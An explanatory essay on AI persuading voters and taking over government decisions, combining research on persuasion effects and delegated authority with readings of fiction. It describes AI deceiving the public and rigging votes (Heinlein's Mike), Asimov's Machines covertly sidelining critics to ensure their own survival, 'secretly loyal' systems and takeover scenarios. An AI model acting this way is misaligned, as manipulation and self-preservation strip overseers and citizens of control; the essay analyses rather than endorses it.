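# AI that persuades voters and takes over government decisions: fiction, evidence and policy debate

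## What would it mean for AI to win over voters and then govern?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could gain political power without using force or breaking the law, through persuasion or delegation. In persuasion, people talk with a chatbot, a language model that answers them in text or speech, and the conversations change what they want from politics and whom they vote for. In delegation, officials hand a system a growing share of a decision, until the system settles matters that the law still assigns to them. A government in which algorithms make or structure public decisions is called an algocracy.

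In an essay for the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup*, the lawyer Jamie Susskind says the democratic process has two basic elements, deliberating and deciding. He adds that governing also requires administration, meaning the record-keeping, welfare payments and allocations that officials handle without a vote on each one. AI that persuades voters affects deliberation, whereas delegating government work to AI can start in administration, which few voters watch, and spread to decisions that ministers and parliaments make.

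*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Persuasion affects which goals voters set, and delegating government decisions to AI affects whether they achieve them. Persuasion would threaten voters' control if one system, or one owner, shaped the goals of a large part of the electorate. Being persuaded is not in itself a loss of control, since canvassers and newspapers change minds all the time and a good argument may help a voter choose her goals better.

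### How researchers measure persuasion

A persuasion effect is the average change in an opinion, intention or action that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group. Suppose researchers ask 2,000 voters whether their town should let an AI system award its contracts, and 38 per cent say yes. The researchers then randomly assign 1,000 of them to talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for the system, and the other 1,000, the control group, to talk with the same chatbot about gardening. Afterwards, 46 per cent of the first group and 41 per cent of the control group say yes.

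The persuasion effect is 46 − 41 = 5 percentage points. The first group moved 8 points, but the control group moved 3 without hearing any argument for the system, perhaps because of a news story that week or because the question itself set people thinking. Random assignment spreads such causes evenly over both groups, apart from chance, so the subtraction removes them. With a thousand people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 9.3 points, so this imaginary study would give fair evidence that the chatbot persuaded people but very little evidence of how strongly.

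The 5 points are also a net figure. Among the thousand people in the first group, the chatbot's arguments may have won over seventy and put off twenty who would otherwise have said yes, a net gain of fifty. The size of the effect depends on what the control group did. A chatbot that wins 5 points more support than a chat about gardening may do no better than a human canvasser. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues compare several trials using the simple difference in average outcomes between groups, but they warn against drawing much from the overall average, because the trials differ in their models, formats, political issues and comparison groups.

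*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) treats attitudes and behaviour as separate outcomes because changing someone's mind and getting a sympathiser to act may take different techniques. A five-point shift in stated opinion does not show how many people would sign a petition, let alone vote differently. It also does not measure the shift across the electorate, since most voters never had the conversation.

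### Delegation as a ladder

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) supplied the vocabulary for the other route in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from "real" (or effective) authority, the effective control over what gets decided. In one of their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

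When officials delegate decisions to AI, much of the effective authority can shift to the AI while the officials keep formal authority. Delegation has four levels, from least to most: the AI advises, drafts, makes a default decision that a human can veto, or decides alone. For example, a town might want a firm to run its school buses for the next six years, and by law the head of procurement chooses among the twelve bidders.

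**Advice.** The system scores the twelve bids against the published criteria and ranks them. The head of procurement has formal authority, and she also has real authority as long as she studies the bids herself. If she opens only the top three, the ranking has already eliminated nine firms. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still give final approval.

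**Drafting.** The system now also writes the evaluation report, the reasons for rejecting each losing firm and the award letter. She edits and signs them. She keeps formal authority but shares effective authority unevenly with the system, because she must write a new justification to overturn its result but only has to sign to accept it. If a losing firm complains, her office will defend the award with reasons she did not write.

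**Default decision with human veto.** The award goes out after five working days unless she objects. She still has formal authority, but only to block awards. The system has effective authority over every award whose file she doesn't open.

**Sole decision.** The system awards the contract and notifies the firms without an official seeing the file first. Formal authority now needs a new legal basis. Either a statute gives the system's output the force of a decision, or the law treats the award as an act of the town council, which adopted the procedure and can repeal it. The system has effective authority over each award, but whoever writes the criteria and updates the software has most of the effective authority over the awards as a whole. A job title doesn't show who holds either kind of authority. Judging by the title alone, Albania's "virtual minister" for public procurement could be on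 any of the four rungs.

Why would a competent official let the veto go unused? Aghion and Tirole's model gives an answer that requires no laziness on her part. A superior and a subordinate are looking for a project. The superior learns what the candidate projects are worth with probability *E*, and raising *E* costs her effort. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. An uninformed superior accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because picking blindly could end in disaster, while the proposal is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the subordinate's preferred project serves her. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

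*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*.

The subordinate has effective authority in the second part of the sum, which comes about with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

The town's head of procurement has time to study eight of her forty awards a month, so *E* = 0.2. If the system produces a usable recommendation 95 per cent of the time, then *e* = 0.95, and 76 per cent of the awards (0.8 × 0.95) go the system's way without her having studied them. If α is 0.9, she gets about 88 per cent of the best attainable result, compared with 20 per cent if she had no system and no other help. Even a rather poor system with an α of 0.5 would bring her 58 per cent. She therefore has good reason to keep approving recommendations she knows are flawed, and that reason grows stronger as her workload increases. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift effective authority downwards. Their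 subordinate is a person with private interests, but the same arithmetic applies to a system without them, whose α could be below 1 because of errors, outdated data or a setting that the supplier chose.

Automation bias makes this problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as the tendency to trust an AI system's outputs without sufficient scrutiny. Both approvals look the same from the outside, but the superior in the model knows that she is uninformed and accepts the proposal as a gamble worth taking, while an official with automation bias may believe that she has checked it.

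So a human signature proves rather little. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is meaningful only when the person giving it can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and, in practice, override the recommendation. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the official may take the blame for outcomes she could not control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds competence and time to these requirements. The head of procurement has forty files but time to review only eight, so approvals of the other 32 would not meet the time requirement.

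### Where persuasion and delegation meet

The most visible way for an AI to both win over voters and govern is to win an election. Where the law allows only human candidates, a sponsor runs in its place, either a person who promises to carry out the AI's decisions or a party backed by a technology firm. Voters then give the sponsor formal authority, and the AI gains effective authority if the sponsor keeps the promise.

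Voters can also approve handing decisions to AI without electing an unusual candidate. Chatbots could persuade a majority that an AI system should award contracts or decide benefit claims, and voters could then approve the change in a referendum or by electing an ordinary party that promises it in its manifesto. The chatbot and the system that takes over the decisions may come from different firms. If one firm supplies both, its chatbot will have helped win support for a policy that brings the firm a government contract. Susskind describes a more radical version, taken from the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos, in which citizens delegate the vote itself and AI systems vote on their behalf hundreds or thousands of times a day.

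In the remaining case, AI persuades officials rather than voters. Officials consult AI advisers, find them useful and come to accept their recommendations. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes this as informal authority, which a system gains when users see it perform well in some field and begin to defer to it, whatever its official role. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) imagine politicians who "ostensibly" make the decisions while they look to AI for what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the law is. Persuasion and delegation are hard to distinguish here, because the advice itself persuades officials to follow it. The AI would also have to persuade only a cabinet and its staff, not the millions of voters an election campaign needs.

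These arrangements differ in how visible they are to the public. People can contest the result of an election or referendum, and they can read a statute that delegates a decision. But an AI adviser can gain influence over a minister without any change in statute. Its role would still count as advice, the lowest rung of the ladder, so a system's rung alone cannot show how much effective authority it has.

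### Whose aims the system serves

Suppose that the town's system steers one contract after another to the same bus company. Training may have left the system with a goal that its developers did not intend, and favouring the company serves that goal. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Or somebody may be using the system, such as a supplier with a stake in the company or a mayor with friends there. Or there may be no intent at all. The company may have won most of the old contracts, the system learned the pattern from the records, and each official assumed that a colleague had looked into it.

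The remedies conflict to some extent. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the first two possibilities as a dilemma for highly capable AI: a misaligned system might take power for itself, while a fully aligned one would give the humans who control it so much power that plausibly nobody can be trusted with it. Better alignment therefore reduces the first risk but may increase the second. The two risks can also be hard to tell apart. *AI-enabled coups* describes "secretly loyal" systems, which would seem to put the law and the good of society first while covertly advancing the interests of a small group. To an auditor, a loyalty that a person built in could look much like a goal that arose by accident.

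Drift has several names. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, calls it "diffusion of responsibility", meaning harm from technology when no one is uniquely accountable for creating or using it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In "active" loss of control, by contrast, systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" for drift on the scale of a civilisation, in which people lose influence over society through many small replacements, with no seizure of power. Chin and colleagues make the underlying argument that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. The town could end up with bus contracts that nobody wanted and no person or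 AI to blame for them.

### Dependence, legitimacy and concentrated influence

An institution depends on an AI system when it can no longer do a task, or check how it is done, without the system. It can lose one of these abilities and keep the other. For example, a procurement office may have enough staff to award a contract by hand but nobody who could find a mistake in the system's scoring. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) similarly distinguishes officials who accept automation because they lack an equally good alternative from those who accept it because they do not understand what the system can do. Critch and Russell compare dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and so end up guarding the trees.

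The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if people believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power or authority meets some standard of justification, which on a widely held view means that it has the right to rule. (Philosophers also say that a state has "effective authority" if people in fact obey it, rightly or not. This is separate from who controls a decision inside an office.) A chatbot that convinces citizens to trust the award system makes that system more legitimate in Weber's sense, but may not give it any more right to decide.

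Concentrated influence is control by a few people or firms over systems that inform many voters or officials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes two ways persuasive AI could produce it. Whoever can most easily obtain and deploy the most capable systems could gain power. Or, if both sides in a campaign can obtain them, the firms that build and control the systems could gain leverage over both. The paper also acknowledges that the technology could disperse power. In government, a single company whose model drafts papers for thirty ministries would have concentrated influence even if it never exercised that influence. An interview with the researcher Rose Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes a more extreme scenario in which elections continue and voters grow richer, but a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment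 and shape the information everyone else receives.

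## How has fiction portrayed machines that win over voters?

Fictional machines have had three different powers over elections, which discussions of the stories often confuse. A machine can predict how people will vote, persuade them to vote differently, or replace their votes with its own result. Suppose a town holds a referendum on letting an AI system award its contracts. If software forecasts 52 per cent for yes, it has only predicted the result, and the count will show how accurate the forecast was. If a chatbot persuades enough people to raise the yes vote to 55 per cent, the count still decides the outcome. If the council cancels the ballot and announces the forecast as the result, the forecast has replaced the votes, and nobody can check it because there is no count to compare it with.

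Prediction can also aid persuasion, because a campaign that can predict how each group of voters would react to a speech can choose which speech to give. A government that trusts its forecasts may question whether it still needs to hold elections.

### A candidate who may be a robot

Isaac Asimov first published the story "Evidence" in a magazine in 1946 and included it in *I, Robot* (1950). Stephen Byerley, a district attorney who boasts that he has never prosecuted an innocent man, is about to run for mayor. To stop him, the political operator Francis Quinn tells the only company that makes robot brains that Byerley is a robot. Quinn's evidence is that nobody has ever seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep. Strict rules keep robots off inhabited worlds, so the accusation threatens both the candidate and the company.

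Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, explains why Quinn will struggle to prove that Byerley is a robot. Every robot must protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, so anyone who breaks one of these rules is human. Following the rules doesn't settle whether Byerley is a robot, because decent people mostly follow them too, and he "may simply be a very good man". An X-ray would settle the question, but Byerley refuses it as a violation of his privacy. When an official arrives with a warrant to search his home for robots, Byerley points out that the warrant describes the house as his, which implies he is human because a robot cannot own property.

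Byerley wins the election with the one test the public understands. While he is addressing a hostile crowd of fifty thousand from a balcony, a heckler dares him to throw a punch, and Byerley knocks the man down. Calvin tells a reporter, "He's human." After the election, Byerley admits to her that his own men spread the rumour that he couldn't hit anyone, and that he arranged the speech so that somebody would challenge him. Calvin replies that a robot could strike a human being only if the "human" were another robot. She also notes that Byerley's disabled old teacher, whom Quinn believed to be the real Byerley and the robot's builder, had spent the months before the speech away in the country.

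The voters' reasoning was valid. If a robot cannot hit a person and Byerley has hit a person, he is not a robot. But his campaign had spread the first premise and may have faked the second by planting the heckler. These tactics don't require superhuman intelligence, and a human candidate could use a rumour, a staged confrontation and an expert's verdict just as effectively. The story never establishes whether Byerley is a machine.

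Calvin believes that Byerley was a robot, and is glad. She says a robot would make the best possible civil executive because it would be incapable of tyranny, corruption or prejudice. She adds that it would leave office after a decent term, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. Her ideal ruler therefore has to deceive voters for as long as it governs. Byerley goes on to lead the world government, and by the time of "The Evitable Conflict" machines manage the economy. He has his body atomised when he dies, so voters never find out whether he was a robot.

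In Marc-Uwe Kling's satirical novel *QualityLand* (2017), an android named John of Us runs for president openly as a machine. His habit of telling people the truth wins him little support.

### One citizen and a computed election

Asimov seems to have taken the idea for "Franchise" (1955) from the news. In 1952 the American broadcaster CBS used a UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, to forecast the presidential election (Computer History Museum, *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*). According to Chinoy's *Battle of the Brains* (2010), histories of computing and journalism often mention that night as quirky but seminal, though few scholars had studied it. UNIVAC only predicted the result, after Americans had voted and while the ballots were being counted.

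Asimov's computer has a similar name, Multivac, and far more power. In the story's version of 2008, the United States has given up ordinary voting to get rid of partisan politics and wasteful spending. The economist Tyler Cowen repeats a description of the machine as half a mile long and three storeys high in Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013). Multivac takes in most of what there is to know about economic and political conditions, then picks one citizen to tell it about the country's mood.

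That year the citizen is Norman Muller, a clerk from Indiana. In a passage quoted in The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, a Secret Service agent tells him that Multivac was looking for "just the most representative American". Muller answers questions for three hours and afterwards remembers only one, which asked what he thought of the price of eggs. He had to admit that he didn't know the price. Multivac combines his answers with the data it already holds and works out who has won every office.

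Like everyone else, Muller never votes, despite the headline in The Forward that only one man gets to vote. His answers are a measurement, and he isn't asked to choose a candidate. A sample of one would be worthless as an opinion poll, so the method makes sense only if Multivac has a nearly complete model of the electorate and needs to measure just a few attitudes that its data cannot capture. Particle physicists later borrowed the idea and named it after Asimov. An "Asimov data set" is a single representative set of results that stands in for a large number of simulated experiments.

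In *Lessons From Isaac Asimov's Multivac* (2017), the philosopher Shannon Vallor writes that the story evokes a technocrat's dream or a dystopia, depending on the reader. Vallor calls Multivac's algorithms inscrutable and says that they "reliably predict" the outcome of the election. The citizens can no longer check that reliability, though. CBS could compare UNIVAC's forecast with the real returns, but Multivac could be ten points out at every election for decades with no vote count to show the error.

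The system is public, and Multivac does not need to change anyone's mind about the candidates. It stands at the top of the ladder of delegation, as a machine that decides alone and with legal authority. Muller begins the story afraid that people will blame him for a bad president and ends it proud that through him the nation has exercised its "free, untrammeled franchise". Asimov's irony is that people can lose the vote openly and lawfully and still feel that they have voted.

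### Manufactured opinion

The August 1955 issue of the magazine *If* carried both "Franchise" and Philip K. Dick's "The Mold of Yancy", according to Big Sky Library's contents list. In Dick's story, machinery is used to shape what people think rather than to interfere in elections. Officials on Earth cannot understand how Callisto, a moon of Jupiter, has become totalitarian without political prisons, terror or extermination camps. The World Dick Made describes how their undercover investigator, Peter Taverner, comes across the broadcasts of John Yancy, a folksy character whose homespun advice has made the population docile.

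Yancy is an invention of the "Yance-men", state-controlled advertisers who give him a view on everything from breakfast cereal to politics. His remarks sound profound but commit him to almost nothing. Viewers who adopt his opinions have no quarrel with one another or the government. This kind of persuasion differs from winning voters over to a party or policy. Surveys of Callistans before and after a broadcast might show no change in support for a measure, because Yancy erodes the habit of forming one's own views.

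With help from Sipling, a disillusioned Yance-man, the investigators decide to keep Yancy but remake him as a man with definite tastes and doubts, whose example will teach the audience to think independently. The happy ending is uncomfortable because the Callistans still take their cue from a man who doesn't exist, and their independence depends on the good intentions of whoever writes his lines.

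In his story notes for *The Golden Man*, Dick says that Yancy is "obviously" President Eisenhower, and recalls a fear in those years that the whole country was turning into one person and a lot of clones. He later reused the story for his novel *The Penultimate Truth*, chiefly for the idea that everything the government tells people is a lie.

Nine years after Yancy, the political scientist Eugene Burdick wrote a novel about a real machine. The Simulmatics Corporation, which the advertising man Ed Greenfield had founded in 1959, sorted American voters into 480 types by traits such as party, class, region and religion, and used an IBM computer to estimate how each type would respond to a candidate's positions. The researchers built the model from about 130,000 old interviews by the polling firms Gallup and Roper. The company's first big customer was John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign.

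UNIVAC predicted who would win an election, whereas Simulmatics predicted what would happen if a candidate said a particular thing. Only the second kind of prediction helps a persuader choose what to say. In an invented example, a speech on civil rights would gain a candidate 4 points among groups that make up 30 per cent of the electorate, cost him 2 points among groups that make up another 40 per cent, and make no difference to the rest. His net gain would be 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points, so he should give the speech. The computer repeats this calculation for every position he might take.

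A gain of 0.4 points would be hard to trust. Spread evenly, 130,000 interviews come to about 270 for each type, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points per type. Some of those errors cancel out when the model adds the groups together. But the interviews covered the previous ten years, so the model relies on an assumption about how people will react to something no candidate has yet tried, and a mistake in that assumption doesn't cancel out.

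Simulmatics advised Kennedy that a strong stand on civil rights would help him, and that he had much to gain from attacking religious bigotry and speaking frankly about his Catholicism. The historian Jill Lepore, who wrote a book about the company, argues that most of what its machine produced was common sense. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than a fifth of a percentage point, so almost anybody who had helped him could claim to have made the difference. An admiring article in *Harper's Magazine*, written by a supposedly freelance writer who worked for Simulmatics, gave the impression that the company had done so, and readers worried that a computer had manipulated the election.

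In Burdick's novel *The 480* (1964), set after Kennedy's assassination, a handful of political professionals try to win the Republican nomination for John Thatch, a charismatic engineer, against the wishes of the party's leaders. They use computer simulations to predict how the public would react to a move before anyone makes it. Voters see a popular outsider and know nothing of the simulations. The professionals do the manipulating, while the computer has no aims and never addresses voters. An appendix prints all 480 voter categories, which Burdick presents as the real list from the Kennedy campaign, so that American readers could look themselves up.

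Simulmatics had given Burdick access to confidential files in the hope of good publicity. Instead, the novel harmed the company's reputation, and the company collapsed in 1970. *The 480* is weak evidence about computers and elections because Burdick repeated the firm's account of how powerful its product was, changing only the moral he drew from it.

### From tool to manipulator

In Dick's and Burdick's fiction, the machines are tools, and the manipulation would stop without the advertisers or consultants who use them. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a machine manipulates people on its own initiative, and Heinlein wants the reader to like the machine.

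Mike is the central computer of the Lunar Authority, which rules a former penal colony on behalf of Earth. He has become conscious, and only Manuel, the technician who repairs him, has noticed. Mike is lonely and fond of practical jokes. When Manuel falls in with two revolutionaries, Mike joins their conspiracy, which he calculates has about a one in seven chance of success. The Authority has put him in charge of the telephones, among much else, so he can listen to its officials and keep the rebels' calls secret.

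Mike also invents the revolution's leader, "Adam Selene", who begins as a voice on the telephone and later appears on screen with a face that Mike generates. Colonists come to trust Selene as their chairman and never learn that he is a computer. After the rebels take power, the colony elects a congress and the conspirators win their seats. Heinlein hints that Mike rigged the result. If he did, he has used all three powers: predicting the course of the revolt, persuading the public to support it, and replacing their votes where persuasion might have fallen short.

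Within the novel, the deception is hard to condemn because the message is true. The Authority does exploit the colonists, and Mike's forecast that its grain shipments will end in famine is sound. The fictitious man gives the colonists good reasons to act in their own interest. Still, they cannot question him, vote him out or ask what he wants, because they do not know what he is. The ending is sad rather than ominous. The Moon wins its independence, but after Earth's bombardment Mike no longer answers Manuel. The computer still works, but the person in it has gone. The new government begins to pass the sort of laws that the revolution's chief theorist had hoped to avoid.

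Most later writers went back to human controllers and gave them better tools. In *Interface* (1994), by Stephen Bury (a joint pseudonym of Neal Stephenson and his uncle), a secret network of investors backs William Cozzano, a state governor who has had a stroke. Surgeons restore his abilities with a brain implant. A hundred citizens, chosen to represent the main types of voter, wear wrist devices that record their physical reactions while he speaks, and his handlers use the readings to steer him through the implant. The campaign doesn't have to predict how a type of voter would respond, as Burdick's simulation did, because it can measure the response and adjust the candidate in mid-sentence. The voters don't know this, and for much of the book Cozzano has little say in it himself. He wins, but an assassin kills him on the day of his inauguration, and a vice-president whom the network does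 not control takes over.

In Ted Chiang's "Liking What You See: A Documentary" (2002), students at a university vote on whether to require everyone there to undergo a reversible treatment that stops the brain from responding to beautiful faces. Shortly before the vote, a group with funding from the cosmetics industry broadcasts a speech against the proposal, using software to adjust the speaker's voice, expressions and gestures to make her as persuasive as possible. The proposal fails, and the manipulation becomes public only afterwards. The software changes the speaker's delivery but not her arguments, so a student could have read the same arguments in a transcript without being swayed by the delivery. Chiang thereby separates the effect of arguments from the effect of delivery, which a single measure of persuasion would combine. Experiments with real chatbots have since tried to distinguish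 between such causes.

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a non-fiction book about the future of AI, with a short story in which a company's secret "Omega Team" builds a system called Prometheus. The team keeps it cut off from the internet and first uses it to earn money, through online piecework and then through films that it makes without actors. The Omegas use the profits to set up news channels around the world, which at first offer only accurate, well-made reporting with plenty of local coverage. Once audiences trust the channels, the Omegas begin to persuade them, with campaigns to calm old conflicts and win support for a programme that includes lower taxes, smaller armies and open borders.

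Parties that favour the programme win elections and cut back the state, and an alliance under the Omegas' influence provides the services that governments have dropped. By the end, a single group runs the planet. People are richer and safer than before, and hardly any of them know that Prometheus exists. Of all these works, Tegmark's story comes closest to showing the whole route from persuasion to government, but it is also the most schematic. The Omegas face no serious rival with a similar system, no leak from inside the team and no electorate that changes its mind, any of which would make the plan much harder.

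In the story, Prometheus is a tool, like Burdick's computer, but it plans the campaigns as well as testing them. Later in the book, Tegmark considers how it might break out and pursue its own goals. Viewers who trusted its news channels would have no way to tell whether it had broken out.

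## How has fiction portrayed government passing to machines?

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", first published in a magazine in June 1950, the head of the world government learns that he no longer governs. Stephen Byerley, the politician from "Evidence" who may be a robot, is finishing his second term as World Co-ordinator in 2052. Each of the Earth's four regions has a giant computer, called the Machine, that works out what the region's industries should produce and where. Nobody has to obey the Machines, but officials and company directors follow their answers because they are good, and war, famine and unemployment have disappeared.

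Byerley is worried about some small errors. World Steel has made 20,000 long tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is producing less than it should, and a food plant in Tientsin is laying men off. World peace depends on the Machines, which are not supposed to make mistakes. Their manufacturer's engineers used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one and repeated the step ten times, so no human, including the engineers, can now check the result. When Byerley gave the steel figures back to the Machine and asked what went wrong, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation."

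Byerley has also visited the four regional governors. Ching Hso-lin in Shanghai cheerfully calls his post a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. He puts the past year's waste at less than a tenth of one per cent of output, and Byerley reminds him that it used to be nearer a thousandth of one per cent. Lincoln Ngoma, who governs the Tropics, regards the Machine as a labour-saving device that his people could do without. The European governor is content to be told what is best. Hiram Mackenzie in the North explains that nobody could feed the Machine false data, since it rejects any figure that doesn't fit the rest of its data.

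### Why the Machines make mistakes

The errors all involve members of the Society for Humanity, a movement of industrialists and engineers who resent taking orders from a computer. Five of World Steel's directors belong to it. So does the canal's former engineer, Francisco Villafranca, who resigned after a cave-in and swore that the Machine had first given him a different answer. Another member lost his iodine plant when the Machine let a more efficient competitor open in the same city without warning him to modernise.

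Byerley concludes that the Society's members are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their correct answers. Deseret News (2026) points out in an article on Asimov's robots that Byerley can't imagine the computers acting against political opponents. Without any request from the Machines, he plans to outlaw the Society and make every applicant for a technical or executive post swear that he isn't a member. He admits that this would mean losing some civil liberties.

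The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the plan will fail because nobody can disobey a Machine in any way that matters. The Machines use each act of disobedience as data for the next answer. For example, if the best output for a steelworks is 100,000 tons and its director always makes 10 per cent more than the Machine recommends, the Machine recommends 90,900 tons. The director makes about 100,000 and believes he has defied the Machine, but his override has changed nothing. This works only if the director is predictable. If his excess varied between nothing and 20 per cent, the same recommendation would produce anything from 90,900 to 109,000 tons.

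So the errors must be deliberate, and Calvin explains them by the First Law, which says that robots must protect humans. Because the Machines work for humanity as a whole, she reasons, the law requires them to protect humanity. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else, and the most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines, so they must protect themselves first. They do this by easing their opponents out of influential jobs with as little harm as possible. The owner of the iodine plant, for example, now works as an engineer for his competitor. The Machines cannot explain themselves, because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer run their own affairs.

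This reasoning is weakest in its claim about disruption. Losing the Machines would be a catastrophe only because the world has stopped planning its economy in any other way, so the Machines' duty to survive grows as people depend on them more. Calvin can't test her theory, and calls it a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Faulty Machines, or Machines that wanted power for its own sake, could have produced the same errors and the same refusal to explain. She assumes that the First Law survived ten rounds of redesign, which the engineers cannot check.

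When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one. She argues that people were always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces they didn't understand, and that the Machines now understand those forces and use them for human good. This is the story's best argument for the Machines, and it is a serious one, because the alternative Byerley remembers is a century of wars with atomic weapons. But the Machines, unlike a drought, remove their critics from their jobs. People could also study economic forces and argue about what to do, whereas Calvin concedes that the Machines might be leading humanity towards a farming society or a caste system without telling anyone.

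People in the story agreed to take economic advice but never agreed to be governed. They can't reverse the change, because any official who tried would find himself "hampered at every turn". Almost everybody benefits; the exceptions are a few executives who have lost status.

### Losing the ability to manage without the machine

The story never tests Ngoma's belief that his region could do without its Machine. In *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster had already written about people who were wrong to believe this. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a room where the Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. HiLobrow's extract, *The Machine Stops (2)*, describes the only book the lecturer Vashti owns, which tells her which button to press if she is hot, cold or at a loss for a word.

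In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", nobody seizes power, and the Machine probably doesn't want anything. A Central Committee still announces decisions, but Forster says it no more causes them than kings caused wars. The better a man knows his own duties on the Machine, the less he understands his neighbour's, until no one understands the whole. The authorities also abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface. Most people accept this calmly because they already thought such trips vulgar, but it removes their only way of living outside the Machine.

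In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti complains about a fault in her music to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that she can complain to it only through the Mending Apparatus. The fault remains, and she eventually hears it as part of the tune. People get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater in the same way. They panic only when the beds fail to appear, and the committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, although it is in France. Soon afterwards the communication system fails everywhere at once, and the civilisation dies.

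The people in Forster's story lose the ability to check the Machine long before they notice that they can't replace it. Each fault is small enough to get used to, and because there is a complaints procedure, everyone assumes somebody is dealing with it. A fault that grew quickly might have alarmed them while a few people could still do repairs.

It is harder to say whether people consented to the Machine's rule. Vashti's generation worships it sincerely, and while it works, everyone seems to live in comfort. But the bones of rebels expelled after an earlier "Great Rebellion" lie outside the exits, and the penalty for serious dissent is still exposure on the surface. At the end Vashti expects some fool to start the Machine again, while her son Kuno, who has seen people living on the surface, says that humanity has learnt its lesson.

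### A public that hands over its problems

Multivac, the computer that replaced the vote in "Franchise", directs the economy in Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958) and holds a complete file on each of four billion people. Every morning it lists the crimes they are likely to commit, so that officers can prevent them. At eighteen, citizens swear an oath at a public ceremony and fill in forms about their innermost thoughts.

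In return for their privacy, people live in a society where murder has almost vanished, and anyone can walk into a Multivac station, type in a personal problem and receive the best available answer within minutes. An official at one of these stations thinks this service matters because peace and prosperity are abstract, and people who give up their privacy want a reward of their own. The personal answers keep the public attached to a system that mainly watches them. Each question also goes into the questioner's file, which improves the next day's predictions.

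Bernard Gulliman, the elected chairman of the crime-prevention board, receives a daily report six inches thick that no human could read. Predicted crime falls by 8 per cent in his first weeks, and he looks forward to credit he has not earned. He next wants Multivac to predict disease as well. Two permanent officials are hiding a report entry from him about a crime much worse than murder, whose probability Multivac puts at 12.3 per cent. They place the suspect, Joseph Manners, under observation and then house arrest, and the probability rises to 17.3 per cent. They then arrest him, though the law forbids arresting a man for a plan, and it reaches 22.4 per cent.

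Multivac has planned the crime, which is its own destruction. When Manners's sixteen-year-old son asks the computer how to free his father, it gives him instructions that would lead him to wreck it by pulling a lever. Because he is a minor, his data are in his father's file, so the officials watch the wrong person. They stop the boy just in time. When one of them asks Multivac what it wants, it says it wants to die.

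The officials had treated the rising probability as a measure of the danger, but their own response to it was causing the danger. They found out only because Multivac had to answer truthfully. Nobody in this story seems able to decline, although the oaths and proud families make consent look stronger than in any of the others. The public can't easily reverse the handover because everybody except the computer wants it to continue.

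Seventeen years later, Asimov wrote about people who do want to end it. In his introduction to *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1975), he says he set the question of man versus machine centuries ahead to clear away the side issues. In the story, catastrophes have killed nearly everyone, and computers saved the survivors before merging into a single Multivac. Five million people live long, comfortable lives among robots that do all the necessary work. Multivac acts as judge, with no prosecution or defence, and can take away a person's permission to work. It lets people say anything they like, because talk changes nothing, and prevents or punishes only acts.

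Asimov gives both sides good arguments. The mathematician Ronald Bakst asks his partner Noreen whether she wants the twentieth century back, and says that people now live securely and happily. Noreen answers that they live worthlessly. She says they needed Multivac's help to survive but could now run the farms and factories themselves, not very well at first and better with practice. The work they choose, she says, is either unimportant or something Multivac can take away. She speaks for a self-appointed "Congress" of fourteen people that can only talk.

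Bakst turns out to agree with her. He has testified against a fellow rebel to gain Multivac's trust, and he brings it a genetics problem too large to solve quickly. The problem involves breeding more contented humans, and his friends think he plans to breed willing slaves. While Multivac is busy, he goes to the one point where a fault would spread through the whole network and pulls a joint apart, and the computer stops working. He tells the fourteen that they are free, and when they stare at him in silence, he asks, "Isn't that what you want?"

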